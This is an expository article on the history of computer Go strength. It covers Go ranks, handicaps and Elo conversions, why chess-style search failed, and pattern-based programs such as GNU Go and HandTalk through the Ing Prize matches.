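# Computer Go strength from pattern-based programs through Monte Carlo tree search to AlphaGo

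## Go, its handicaps and its ranks

Computer Go is the field of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that play Go, a two-player board game that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. The first program dates from 1968. For nearly forty years the best programs played like weak amateurs, even as programs for chess, checkers and Othello overtook the human world champions. In October 2015 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that this was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap, which observers had thought was at least a decade away.

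Since long before Go programs existed, players have measured gaps in strength by how many free stones the weaker player needs to win about half the games.

### The rules

Go is played on a grid of 19 horizontal and 19 vertical lines, which cross at 361 points. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point, starting with Black, and stones never move after they are placed. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. A stone has up to four liberties in the middle of the board, three at the edge and two in a corner. Stones of one colour on adjacent points form a string and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy string captures it and removes its stones as prisoners. Filling the last liberty of one's own string is illegal unless the move captures something, and a rule called ko stops players from taking and retaking the same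 stone forever. The game ends when both players pass. Under the scoring in the British Go Association's *How to Play*, each player then counts one point for every prisoner and one for every empty point their stones surround, which is called territory. In the association's sample game, Black finishes with 15 points of territory and one prisoner, White finishes with 17 points of territory, and White wins 17 to 16.

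Moving first is worth about 7 points by the American Go Association's estimate, so White, who moves second, receives compensation called komi. The association (1991) set komi at 5½ points. A komi of 7½ later became common, and AlphaGo and Fan Hui played with it. The half point rules out a draw.

Under the capture rule, a string that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both and cannot legally fill either while the other is open. A surrounded string that cannot make two eyes is usually dead, and the opponent need not capture it, because it comes off the board at the end of the game. This makes positions hard to judge, since the score depends on which stones would die if play continued, and finding that out can mean reading many moves ahead.

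Beginners learn on smaller boards, usually 9×9 or 13×13, and researchers have also used the 9×9 board, where a game takes perhaps forty or fifty moves. Strength on 9×9 does not carry over to 19×19. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues rated the programs of their day at professional level on 9×9 but only at strong amateur level on 19×19 (*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, 2012). A program's win over a professional is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the board size.

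### Handicap stones and ranks

In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places two to nine stones on the board before White's first move. In a "one-stone" handicap, Black moves first and White receives no komi, or only the half point that prevents a draw. The handicap is one stone for each rank between the players, so amateur ranks measure relative strength. If two players are four ranks apart, four stones should give each about an even chance of winning.

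A free move is worth roughly 14 points, about twice as much as the right to move first, because a player who passes loses the first-move advantage and gives it to the opponent. Komi is therefore worth about half a move. Silver and colleagues count an ordinary handicap of K stones as K − ½ free moves, and a handicap in which White keeps the komi as K − 1. They used the second kind when they tested AlphaGo against other programs, so the four stones AlphaGo gave those programs amounted to three free moves.

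Amateur ranks begin with the kyu grades, whose numbers fall as a player improves. On KGS, an internet server where both people and programs played rated games, beginners start at 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu. The next rank is 1 dan, and dan numbers rise with strength. There is no rank zero, so a 3 kyu is four ranks below a 2 dan, and KGS's *Rating System* uses this pair as its example of a four-stone game. The scale's limits vary between organisations. The Nihon Ki-in's *Dan and Kyu ranks*, from Japan's Go association, has amateurs begin at 25 kyu, the level of someone who understands when a stone is about to be captured, and go up to 8 dan, while KGS goes up to 9 dan. The levels in between also drift apart among groups of players who seldom meet, so one country's 2 kyu may be another's 5 kyu.

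Professional dan ranks are a separate scale from 1 to 9, often written 1p to 9p. Professional associations award them, and KGS displays them without calculating them. Each step is worth a third of a handicap stone or less, and the whole distance from 1p to 9p is only about two or three stones. A professional 2 dan is much stronger than an amateur 2 dan, and the Nihon Ki-in calls the professional ranks "incomparably stronger". That slightly overstates the gap between top amateurs and new professionals. The best amateurs can compete with some professionals, and the European Go Federation treats a new professional as equal to an amateur 7 dan. The best players in the world are clearly stronger than an ordinary 9p, but there is no higher rank to give them.

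Papers on computer Go often call a program a "strong amateur", which means it ranks somewhere in the amateur dan grades. Silver and colleagues apply the phrase to the programs that came just before AlphaGo, and list the highest rank each had reached on KGS: 6 dan for the commercial programs Crazy Stone and Zen, and 2 dan for the free program Pachi. GNU Go, a free program built on older methods, had reached 5 kyu. Gelly and colleagues write of programs at "human-master levels", but their chart of ranks puts every amateur from 1 dan to 7 dan under "Master". If a 7 dan equals a 1p, a 6 dan is about one stone weaker than the weakest professionals and three or four stones weaker than a typical 9p. That estimate assumes that KGS and European dan ranks are equivalent, which is only roughly true.

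### Elo ratings

A stone is a coarse unit, and programs can play each other thousands of times, so researchers usually report their strength as an Elo rating. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system for chess. As Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, explains, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a lead of d points, the stronger player's chance of winning is

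P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a lead of 230 rating points has a 79% chance of winning, since 230/400 is 0.575, 10^(−0.575) is about 0.266, and 1/1.266 is about 0.79. Silver and colleagues equate this gap with roughly one amateur dan on KGS. The technical appendix to their paper prints the formula with e instead of 10, which would give only 64%, so their 79% comes from the standard formula. A lead of zero gives 50%, 400 gives 91% and 800 gives 99%.

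After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the chance of winning that the formula gave the player beforehand, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. If two equal players meet and K is 40, the winner gains 20 points and the loser drops 20. An expected win changes the ratings very little. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone on a list would not change them. A rating of 2,900 on one list can't be compared with a 2,900 on another unless some players connect the two lists.

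The Elo formula also assumes that odds multiply from one pairing to the next. Suppose A beats B in 80% of games and B beats C in 80%. Each pairing has odds of four to one, so the formula gives A odds of sixteen to one against C, or a 94.1% chance of winning. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2016) also includes a curve based on the normal distribution, which gives 95.4%. The difference is small over two steps, but it matters more when a weak program and a very strong one are so far apart that only a chain of programs in between connects them.

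KGS fits a curve of the same shape to ranks, with a steepness that varies with the strength of the players, according to its *Rating System Math*. Labelle calculates from those figures that one rank is worth about 148 Elo points among players of 5 kyu and below but 226 from 2 dan upwards, so the same difference in stones corresponds to a larger Elo difference among stronger players.

### Why the chess approach failed

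Chess programs search a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch leading to a new position, and each reply is a branch from there, continuing down to the finished games. Minimax search calculates the value of a position from the bottom of this tree upwards, assuming that each side will choose the move that is best for itself.

Gelly and colleagues draw a small game tree three moves deep, with results scored from Black's side. Black has two possible first moves, A and B. If Black plays A, White has two replies. One leaves Black a final choice between +7 and +3, the other a choice between −4 and −2. Black would take +7 from the first and −2 from the second, so White picks the second. If Black plays B, White's replies lead to +9 and −4, and White picks the −4. Black should therefore play A and accept −2. The +9 under B is the best result on the tree, but Black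 can't get it against a competent opponent.

A program can save work when searching the same tree. Once it has calculated that A is worth −2, it can abandon B as soon as it finds the reply worth −4, without examining the other reply. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the answer.

In a real game the program cannot search to the end, so it stops after some number of moves and applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates from the position alone who is ahead and by how much. Minimax then treats these estimates as final results. This works well in chess, because counting the pieces, weighted by value, already gives a decent estimate. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the strongest chess program of the time, Deep Thought, as an alpha-beta search about ten moves deep (counting each side's moves separately)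 with a finely tuned evaluation function, fast hardware and a large book of openings. Its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Go has a far larger game tree than the other games in the table. The table gives Allis's estimates for the first three games and the estimates Silver and colleagues use for Go. The last column is the first number raised to the power of the second.

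| Game | Legal moves per turn | Moves per game | Possible sequences of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 2.8 | 70 | 10³¹ |
| Othello | 10 | 58 | 10⁵⁸ |
| Chess | 35 | 80 | 10¹²³ |
| Go | 250 | 150 | 10³⁶⁰ |

These numbers are rounded, and other sources give different ones. Gelly and colleagues give about 200 legal moves per turn and 300 turns per game for Go, compared with 37 and 57 for chess. They quote the same totals as the table, but those totals do not follow from their counts.

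The total number of possible move sequences cannot be the whole reason Go was hard, though people often cite it. No computer can search the 10¹²³ sequences in chess either, yet programs learned to beat the best human chess players. The number of moves available per turn matters more directly. Looking four moves ahead without pruning means examining about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Still, the effort needed to search ten moves deep in chess would get a program six or seven moves deep in Go, which is hardly a crippling disadvantage.

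The worse problem was evaluating the positions at the end of the search. All stones are alike, so a program cannot add up piece values as in chess, and the number of captured stones is a poor predictor of who will win. Counting territory does not work well either, because most of it is unsettled for much of the game, and a player with less of it often has a better strategic position elsewhere that turns into points a hundred moves later. Gelly and colleagues judged that the best known evaluation functions assessed positions at the level of a beginner. Searching six moves ahead with such a function does not produce a strong player.

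Results on the small board support this reading. A 9×9 board has only 81 points, so the number of legal moves is much closer to that of chess, and games are shorter. Yet according to the same paper, programs were also at weak kyu level on this board until 2006. That year, researchers worked around the missing evaluation function by using playouts, which are fast simulated games from a position to the end, and programs reached dan ranks within a few years.

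*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than thirty years to get from the level of a human beginner, which they had passed by 1987, to superhuman play in 2017. AlphaGo took very little of that time to advance from strong amateur level to beyond the best professionals. How many years would programs have needed to improve that much at their earlier pace, and what caused the jump? DeepMind used new methods, but it also had far more computing power, data and staff than most earlier Go programmers.

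## How the strength of Go programs was rated, and how far the ratings can be compared

No single measure of Go program strength covers the whole period from the 1980s to 2016. In the 1990s, programs played a handful of public games a year against people, with enormous handicaps. From about 2005, they played large numbers of rated games on internet servers, and in 2016 DeepMind published its own Elo scale. Estimating how many years of earlier progress AlphaGo's advance was worth therefore requires converting between scales, and the choice of conversion can change the estimate by a factor of two or more.

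### Handicap matches

The longest record comes from exhibition games. On computer-go.info, Nick Wedd listed public matches between people and leading programs, with the person's rank, the handicap and often the hardware and time limits. His list of 19×19 games starts in 1989. Many of the early games were for the Ing prizes, which a Taiwanese foundation offered to programs that could beat inseis (trainee professionals) at smaller and smaller handicaps. These inseis were mostly in their early teens and about as strong as a European 6 dan. Most of the prizes required a program to win two games out of three.

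Wedd also plotted the results as ranks, using conversion rules given in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. The rules count each amateur grade as the usual one stone, at every level, and each professional grade as a third of a stone. A professional 1 dan counts as an amateur 6⅓ dan, so a professional 9 dan counts as an amateur 9 dan. A handicap of n stones counts as n − ½ grades.

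In November 1997 three inseis each gave 11 stones to HandTalk, then the world's leading program, and HandTalk beat two of them. With the ranks numbered so that 1 dan is 1, 1 kyu is 0 and 2 kyu is −1, the rules imply that a 6 dan who gives 11 stones should have an even game against a player at 6 − 10½ = −4½. This is halfway between 5 and 6 kyu, which Wedd calls 6 kyu. On the graph, the two wins make it "slightly improbable" that HandTalk was weaker than 7 kyu, and the loss makes it slightly improbable that it was stronger than 5 kyu.

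Three games are only slight evidence of HandTalk's rank. If it had really been 9 kyu, three ranks weaker than the test implies, it would have won 26% of such games, assuming about 60 Elo points per rank, which is reasonable for that level. It would still have won two out of three about one time in six.

The ratings have smaller uncertainties too. A result against a 1p is rated two-thirds of a rank higher on the European scale, where a 1p equals a 7 dan, than on Wedd's. The Ing Foundation called an 11-stone handicap "10 moves", which Wedd suspects caused some of the mistakes in other published versions of the prize table.

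### KGS and European ranks

On KGS, programs could earn a rank from many games against ordinary players, which the matches could not provide. KGS computes each rank from a player's ranked 19×19 games over the previous 180 days. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found general agreement among Go programmers that these ranks measured strength well. The estimates for earlier years are much worse. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go and supplied some of those estimates, warned that programs had seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

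A rating system needs something to stop its scale from drifting. According to KGS's *Anchors*, the server picks regular players with stable ranks as anchors, assigns each a fixed rank, and shifts everyone's rating until the anchors' average matches their assigned ranks. KGS stopped publishing the anchors' names because players who knew they were anchors played fewer rated games and saved them for days when they were at their best. The server does not tie its ranks to European or American ones, and it replaces an anchor who stops playing or improves by a couple of stones. A 5 dan program of 2012 and a 5 dan program of 2015 are therefore equally strong only if a changing group of anonymous amateurs kept the scale steady.

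The EGF rating, or GoR, comes from tournament games between people, so most programs never had one, but researchers use it to place the programs' human opponents. The European Go Database, which covers tournaments since 1996, sets 1 dan at 2,100 points and adds 100 for each amateur grade up to 7 dan, at 2,700. The first professional grade, 1p, is also set at 2,700, and each further grade adds 30, up to 2,940 for 9p.

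The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020) reported some evidence that European ratings had deflated, so that a 2 dan in 2000 whose play never changed would have been a 1 dan by 2020. Programs measured against European ranks would then seem to improve about a twentieth of a stone a year more slowly than they did, which is a small error compared with the others. In April 2021 the federation introduced a new formula. According to a letter from its secretary, reproduced by jlt and gennan in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, the change raised the ratings of players around 1 dan by about 60 to 100 points.

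A player's rank can differ between organisations, as the ranks of two members of the forum Life in 19×19 show in *Revised European go ratings*. Uberdude's profile lists 4 dan in Britain and on KGS but 7 dan on another server, OGS. Pio2001 held 12 kyu in France and, at the same time, a European rating of 13 kyu and a European rank of 11 kyu.

KGS also excludes games with handicaps of more than six stones from its ratings, and the European database gave no weight to games with more than nine. According to KGS, the effect of a handicap is probably not linear beyond a few stones. Programs won all their Ing prizes at 11 stones or more, so the best evidence of their strength in the 1990s comes from games that neither system would have rated.

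### Elo lists for programs and professionals

On CGOS, the Computer Go Server, programs play only each other. The server pairs them automatically and gives them Elo ratings, and a reference program with a constant rating keeps the scale fixed. Programs play so many games there that small improvements can show up in their ratings, but these ratings have no direct link to human ranks.

The site goratings.org rates professionals from their games against one another. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, devised its method, which re-estimates each player's whole rating history as new results arrive. A professional's rating for a given date can therefore change later.

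For the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues ran their own tournament between AlphaGo and other programs at five seconds a move. They fixed the rating scale by setting Fan Hui's rating at 2,908, and they related the scale to amateur ranks using the KGS ranks of some of the programs. Fan Hui was the only person on the scale, and the games against him had longer time limits. Wedd lists his European rating as 2,759, which is 149 points lower because the scales differ.

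### How many Elo points make a rank

A rank is worth more Elo points among strong players, as on KGS, because they are more consistent and a one-stone advantage wins them more games. In *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, a 2020 discussion with moha, gennan estimated that a rank spans about 50 Elo points near 10 kyu, 100 near 1 dan and 200 near 7 dan.

The federation's own documentation offers a check. Under the formula in use until 2021, a player's chance against someone D points stronger was, apart from a tiny correction,

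P = 1 / (1 + e^(D/a))

where a fell from 150 at 10 kyu to 100 at 1 dan and 70 at 7 dan. Since a rank is 100 points, a 1 dan should beat a 2 dan with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. In Elo terms a 27% chance means a deficit of 174 points. The same calculation gives 116 points at 10 kyu and 248 at 7 dan. These widths also grow with strength, but they start at more than twice gennan's figure and rise less steeply.

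gennan took the lower figures from the results in the European database, not from the formula, and the formula fitted those results badly. Aleš Cieply, who created the rating system, had already noticed the mismatch in games from 1996 to 2001. In 2020 the federation's commission proposed a = (3200 − rating)/6 to match the observed win rates. The table converts each source to Elo points per rank.

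| Source | 10 kyu | 1 dan | 7 dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| gennan's estimate | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Cieply's fit, 2001 | 55 | 101 | 203 |
| Commission's proposal, 2020 | 50 | 95 | 208 |
| European formula until 2021 | 116 | 174 | 248 |
| KGS | 148 | between 148 and 226 | 226 |

The first three rows agree closely, but two of them evidently come from the same person. Dave de Vos did the commission's analysis, and the secretary's letter credits de Vos with a website that gennan describes as gennan's own project. Cieply's fit is separate work on an earlier set of games.

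There are also two reasons to think these three rows are too low. Cieply blamed the mismatch on the McMahon system, which pairs players who have the same score. A lower-ranked player therefore tends to meet a higher-ranked one after winning several games, often while playing above their rating, and so wins more of these games than the ranks predict. The *Elo Win Probability Calculator* adds that random error in the ratings makes the better-rated player's advantage look smaller than it is. The true widths are probably somewhat above 50, 100 and 200. Still, in every row a rank is worth between one and a half and four times as many Elo points at 7 dan as at 10 kyu.

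Some rating systems use the same number of points per rank at all levels. Labelle's calculator lists about 270 for the American Go Association and about 50 for the server IGS. It also lists several values from DeepMind. The figure caption in DeepMind's paper gives 230 points per rank, but the axis of the same figure implies about 160, and the results of AlphaGo's handicap games against other programs imply between 153 and 187. A gap of 1,000 points is 4.3 stones at 230 points per stone and 6.5 stones at 153.

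### What "one stone a year" means in Elo

Grace concluded that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. By gennan's figures, one stone is worth 50 Elo points near 10 kyu, 100 near 1 dan and 200 near 7 dan, so a program that gained a stone in a year would beat its previous version in 57%, 64% and 76% of games respectively. The old European formula would put the yearly gains for the same levels at 116, 174 and 248 points.

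A program that gains stones at a steady rate therefore gains Elo points at an accelerating rate. Adding up the commission's formula rank by rank gives about 670 points for the ten ranks from 10 kyu to 1 dan, and about 820 for the six ranks from 1 dan to 7 dan. At one stone a year, a jump of 1,000 Elo points equals twenty years of prior progress near 10 kyu, ten near 1 dan and five near 7 dan. AlphaGo's predecessors played at strong amateur level, so the shorter figures apply. Dividing AlphaGo's gain by an Elo rate averaged over the kyu years would greatly exaggerate the number of years it represents.

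Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) mix rating scales in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They report that Go programs gained an average of 84 Elo points a year from the 1970s onwards. They inferred each program's rank from its handicap games against people, then looked up the European rating for that rank. On the European scale, 84 points is 0.84 of a rank at any level, which fits Grace's estimate. But 84 European points equal 84 Elo points only near 1 dan. They equal about 40 Elo points near 10 kyu and about 170 near 7 dan. The paper also compares AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, at 5,135 points with the human champion Shin Jinseo at 3,800. Neither number can be a European rating, since a 9-dan professional has 2,940 on that scale.

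Nobody knows how many Elo points a stone is worth above the level of the best humans. gennan at first expected the value to grow without limit as play approached perfection. moha replied with the example of a player who alternates between drawing and losing by one point against a perfect opponent, and so scores 25%. This player is 200 Elo points below perfection and loses half a point per game on average, which suggests a ceiling of 400 Elo points per point of score. Another member, lightvector, objected that chess games end only in a win, a draw or a loss, so the same argument would allow a range of just 800 Elo points, and real chess players span far more than that.

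gennan did convert DeepMind's ratings into an extended professional scale, with AlphaGo Fan at 7p and AlphaGo Zero at "20p". At 30 European points a grade, those 13 grades amount to about four stones. The conversion extrapolates a curve fitted to human games, so it is a guess.

### Hardware, time limits and few games

Ratings describe a program on a particular machine. In August 2008 MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, an 8-dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap, using a supercomputer with 800 nodes of four cores each. Four weeks later Crazy Stone beat Kaori Aoba, a 4-dan professional, with an eight-stone handicap on an eight-core system. Under Wedd's rules, both games count as a win against a 1 kyu, although MoGo had 400 times as many cores. According to Grace, a program of that period won about 65% of its games against a copy with half the computing power, and each further doubling added less.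 Spreading a search over many machines also wastes some of their power. MoGo's advantage was therefore smaller than the number of cores suggests, but the two results are still not equal evidence about the software. KGS ranks have the same problem, because owners could run their programs on any hardware and tended to use better hardware for more important tournaments.

Time limits matter for a similar reason. A program with less time can examine fewer positions, and people also play worse in a hurry, but not necessarily to the same degree. The European database leaves out games with less than 30 minutes because their results are less consistent, while Wedd's list includes games at 30 seconds a move. In 2016 Zen beat Yongil Ha, a 6p, in an even game at that speed, but lost two games out of three to Cho Chikun, a 9p, with two hours each. Cho's higher rank may explain part of the difference.

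The setting of a game can also weaken the human player. At an event in 2005, a nervous 13-year-old boy, about 6 dan, played The Many Faces of Go on a stage while a professional commented. He played to avoid blunders, gave up many points in the endgame, and lost after giving the program a 15-stone handicap.

More games shrink the error only slowly. With 50 games between two equal programs, the 95% margin is about 14 percentage points either way, or roughly 100 Elo points. In *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search*, Molom-Ochir, Morris and colleagues (2026) played 50 games per pairing among seven programs on the 9×9 board, and they rightly decline to separate programs that finished 21 and 67 points apart. Their conversion to human ranks is less sound, because it joins an Elo list for 9×9 programs to a rating scale for people on the full board. They gave GNU Go a European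 rating of 1,500 and measured the others from there, which put the program KataGo at about 3,200. They call this the strong amateur range, but it is well above the 2,940 of a 9-dan professional. It is also where the scale ends, because the variable *a* in the commission's formula falls to zero at 3,200.

### Related programs and familiar opponents

Elo gaps between successive versions of one program tend to overstate the real improvement, because a new version may learn to exploit a specific mistake of the old one without playing much better against anyone else. If each version wins 55% of its games against the one before, each step adds 35 Elo points and a hundred steps add 3,500, whether or not the last version would do that much better against outsiders. In April 2020, when the free program Leela Zero had reached about 16,000 points on a scale where random play is zero, a forum member,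 moha, observed that the rating could keep climbing long after the program stopped improving. Another member suspected that a 100–0 score between two versions would point to a bug in the loser, such as blindness to a particular sequence of moves. Nobody in the discussion measured the inflation, so the ratings can't be corrected for it. The best safeguard is to test a program against unrelated programs and people.

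People can also learn a program's mistakes. Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5 kyu, spent many games looking for HandTalk's weaknesses and then beat it after giving it a large handicap. The introduction to Wedd's list on computer-go.info gives the handicap as 20 stones, but the table below it lists 17 stones for that game and 20 for a win over another program, Go++, so the introduction may have combined the two. Both games were played in 1998 or earlier. Under Wedd's rules, losing with 17 stones puts HandTalk between 21 and 22 kyu, about 16 ranks below its result against the inseis. Gailly had the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the one that competed for the prize, but Wedd thought Gailly's practice mattered more. Wedd's graph leaves out games with handicaps of 18 stones or more, including the 20-stone game and one in which Martin Müller, a 5 dan, gave The Many Faces of Go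 29 stones and won.

HandTalk's 6 kyu rating therefore reflected its strength against opponents who hardly knew it. On KGS, the same people could play a program repeatedly, which would tend to lower its rank. A trend line from the 1990s matches to KGS ranks may therefore understate the progress in between.

The programs that appeared from 2006 were harder to study, because their play had a large random element, so they did not reliably repeat a blunder. Experience against them still seems to have helped human players. At an event in Taiwan in February 2009, in every series against MoGo where each side won at least one game, the human lost the first game and won the rest. Later, much weaker opponents beat even superhuman programs by finding a flaw and aiming for it.

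| Scale | Period | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Handicap matches, by Wedd's rules | 1989–2017 | Reading an exact rank from two or three games with very large handicaps |
| KGS ranks | Main source for programs, 2005–2016 | Crediting the software with gains that came from better hardware |
| EGF ratings | 1998 onwards, with a new formula in 2021 | Treating European points as Elo points |
| CGOS ratings | Mid-2000s onwards | Taking a lead over similar programs for an equal lead over people |
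| goratings.org | 2010s onwards | Comparing its numbers directly with European ratings |
| DeepMind's Elo scale | 2015–2016 | Dividing by 230 to get stones at every level |

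## Programs built on patterns and hand-written knowledge, 1968–2005

Until 2006, the strongest Go programs used knowledge that people had written into the code as rules, formulas and diagrams of typical situations. In 1968, Albert Zobrist wrote what Grace counts as the first Go program, as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. *Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001) mentions an earlier program by D. Lefkovitz, from 1960, but credits Zobrist's with the first win over a person, an absolute beginner.

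Zobrist's program relied mainly on an influence function, a formula that estimates which player controls each part of the board. Every stone adds a value to the points around it, with opposite signs for Black and White, and the value shrinks with distance. The sum at an empty point indicates who is likely to own it. Later programs used the same idea with different formulas. In Go Intellect, influence halved with each step from the stone, while in The Many Faces of Go it was proportional to one divided by the distance. If black stones count as positive, a point two steps from a black stone and three steps from a white one gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 in Go Intellect and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 in The Many Faces of Go, so both programs count it as leaning towards Black.

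On its own, this formula gives a stone that is about to die as much influence as a safe one. In the late 1970s Bruce Wilcox designed a program that reasoned about whole groups of stones, and it became the first to play better than an absolute beginner. Around 1990 the program Goliath made heavy use of pattern libraries, which store small diagrams of common situations and the moves to play in them. By the end of the 1990s the best programs combined influence, groups and patterns with many small searches, each confined to one part of the board.

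### How GNU Go chose a move

Most developers of commercial programs kept their methods secret, but anyone could read the code of GNU Go. The GNU Go manual describes how the program analyses the position, proposes moves and then scores each one. The program never looks ahead over the whole board.

The analysis begins with strings, which GNU Go's *Worms and Dragons* calls worms. GNU Go counts each string's stones and liberties, then runs a local search to find out whether the opponent can capture it and which moves would capture or save it. The search stops as soon as the string reaches five liberties.

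GNU Go then joins strings into larger groups, called dragons, which the opponent cannot split. It recognizes some connections from stored patterns, but checks most with a small minimax search in which one side tries to link two strings and the other tries to cut them. If a dragon looks weak, the program runs another search to check whether the dragon can make two eyes or escape. If neither of two adjacent opposing dragons is alive, it searches the race between them to see which would capture the other.

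GNU Go calculates influence twice, before and after it identifies the dragons. In the second calculation, according to the GNU Go manual, the stones of a dead dragon have no influence, and the influence of other stones depends on how strong their dragons are. Each point then receives a territory value between −1 and +1, which represents how likely it is to become one player's territory. This formula tends to award territory in places that the opponent could still invade, so GNU Go uses a database of patterns to add influence for the invader there.

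GNU Go proposes moves only after this analysis. One part of the program suggests moves that capture or rescue strings, another suggests moves that kill or save a dragon whose life depends on who plays first, and an opening database supplies moves for the start of the game. The pattern matcher also suggests moves, and the GNU Go manual calls it probably the most important of these parts. It compares the board with the pattern library in all eight rotations and reflections. Some patterns carry a condition, such as a minimum number of liberties, which the program may need another local search to check. Each suggested move comes with one or more reasons, such as connecting two strings, cutting them apart or expanding territory.

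Most of a move's score comes from its effect on territory. The program adds hand-tuned amounts for benefits other than territory, such as strengthening a weak group, and plays the move with the highest total. If no move scores above 6.0, it tries an extra set of endgame patterns.

Scoring moves by the reasons for playing them made up for a weakness in scoring positions. Müller explains in *Counting the Score* that many good moves hardly change the estimate of territory, and a move that defends against a hidden threat may even lower it. He also found that evaluating positions by territory alone led to greedy play that spread the stones too thinly. Programmers therefore gave bonuses and penalties to the kinds of moves that this evaluation misjudged.

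### How one mistake spread

Each stage of the analysis uses the results of earlier ones, so an error about one group can make all the later results wrong. Bouzy's program Indigo works this way. It evaluates a position by counting +1 for each of Black's points and −1 for each of White's. It treats a group as dead if it has too few eyes, too little open space around it, no friendly group to connect to, and no enemy neighbour that it could beat in a fight. Indigo then changes the dead group's colour, merges it with the enemy stones around it, and looks for more dead groups until it finds none.

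Suppose Indigo wrongly decides that ten black stones surrounding five empty points are dead. It then counts those 15 points for White instead of Black, a 30-point error in a game that can be decided by half a point. The error can also spread to a neighbouring black group that was safe only because it could connect to those ten stones. Indigo may judge that group dead as well and count it for White too.

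An error in the other direction is just as harmful. GNU Go's life-and-death analysis suggests a rescue only for a dragon it has classed as critical, so if it classes an endangered dragon as safe, it won't suggest a move to save the dragon, however good the rest of the analysis is.

HandTalk, by Chen Zhixing, dominated computer Go from 1993 to 1997. Mistakes of this kind decided one of its rare defeats in those years, against The Many Faces of Go. According to the University of Alberta's *Computer Go 1988, 1994 and 2000*, HandTalk's move 99 lost a group at the bottom of the board, and its move 141 let a dead group in the centre escape. The Many Faces of Go had a big lead by then. It blundered at move 158, but HandTalk failed to exploit the mistake.

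A human player could deliberately provoke errors in these programs. The University of Alberta's *Two Representative Computer Go Games* describes the 1998 game in which Müller gave The Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and won by six points. The program spent too many moves trying to rescue a corner group that Müller had reduced to one eye. Müller then cut off a second group and killed it with a combination that exploited a hidden link between two eye spaces that had each looked safe. Most of the program's moves were reasonable, but it made just enough mistakes to lose. A few months later, the program won the Ing Cup, the leading tournament for Go programs.

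Local searches that test each area separately tend to miss such links. In Müller's example, two corners are each safe territory for White when considered alone, but a single black move threatens both. White can answer only one threat, and Black destroys the other corner.

Programs could do far better on isolated problems than in whole games. Thomas Wolf's GoTools solved life-and-death problems rated at amateur 5 dan and found an error in a published problem dictionary. But it worked only on completely enclosed areas with at most 13 empty points, so it was of little use in real games.

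Adding knowledge did not reliably fix the mistakes, because the rules interfered with one another. One move might connect two strings, save one of them and secure territory. If three rules each reward it for largely the same benefit, the program overrates the move, and a new rule that is correct on its own can make this worse. GNU Go needed a large set of heuristics, partly to avoid such double counting. An earlier version used move values, which its developers replaced with reasons for moves that a single part of the program scores. According to GNU Go's *move generation*, this made tuning easier. Bouzy and Cazenave warn that programs that build their groups from connections may similarly overrate connecting and link up all their stones before doing anything else.

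Some rules existed only to override others. For example, if GNU Go was clearly ahead and the opponent had just played inside a dead group, the program changed the group's status from dead to unknown and generated moves again, so that it could attack the group once more to be safe. Programmers also had no good way to check whether a change had improved the evaluation. Müller lists measuring the quality of an evaluation function as an unsolved problem.

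### The Ing Prize and the ranks it implied

The Ing Foundation held its tournament for programs from 1985 to 2000. In most of the later years, the winning program played young human players for an additional prize. The table gives the 19×19 challenge games on Wedd's list at computer-go.info.

| Year | Program | Handicap | Opponents | Program's wins | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Goliath | 17 stones | A 16-year-old 6 dan | 0 of 1 | No |
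| 1991 | Goliath | 17 stones | Three young 5 dans | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| 1991 | Goliath | 15 stones | Three young 5 dans | 0 of 3 | No |
| 1993 | HandTalk | 15 stones | Three 12-year-old 3 dans | 1 of 3 | No |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | 15 stones | Three top youth players | 0 of 3 | No |
| 1995 | HandTalk | 15 stones | Youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| 1995 | HandTalk | 13 stones | Youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 2 of 3 | Yes |
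| 1996 | HandTalk | 11 stones | Three young players | 0 of 3 | No |
| 1997 | HandTalk | 11 stones | Three inseis | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| 1998 | The Many Faces of Go | 9 stones | Three inseis | 0 of 3 | No |
| 1999 | Go4++ | 9 stones | Three inseis | 0 of 3 | No |
| 2000 | Wulu | 9 stones | Three inseis | 0 of 3 | No |

The four prizes were worth between 100,000 and 250,000 Taiwanese dollars. The foundation also offered 40 million, well over a million US dollars, to a program that could win four out of seven games without a handicap, but no program came close.

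Grace's 2013 report finds that progress in these results was a bit under one stone a year and very uneven. The winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in 1995, then did not change in the three years after 1997. Part of the unevenness comes from the rules, because the prize handicaps went down in steps of two stones, so a program that had improved by one stone could not show it.

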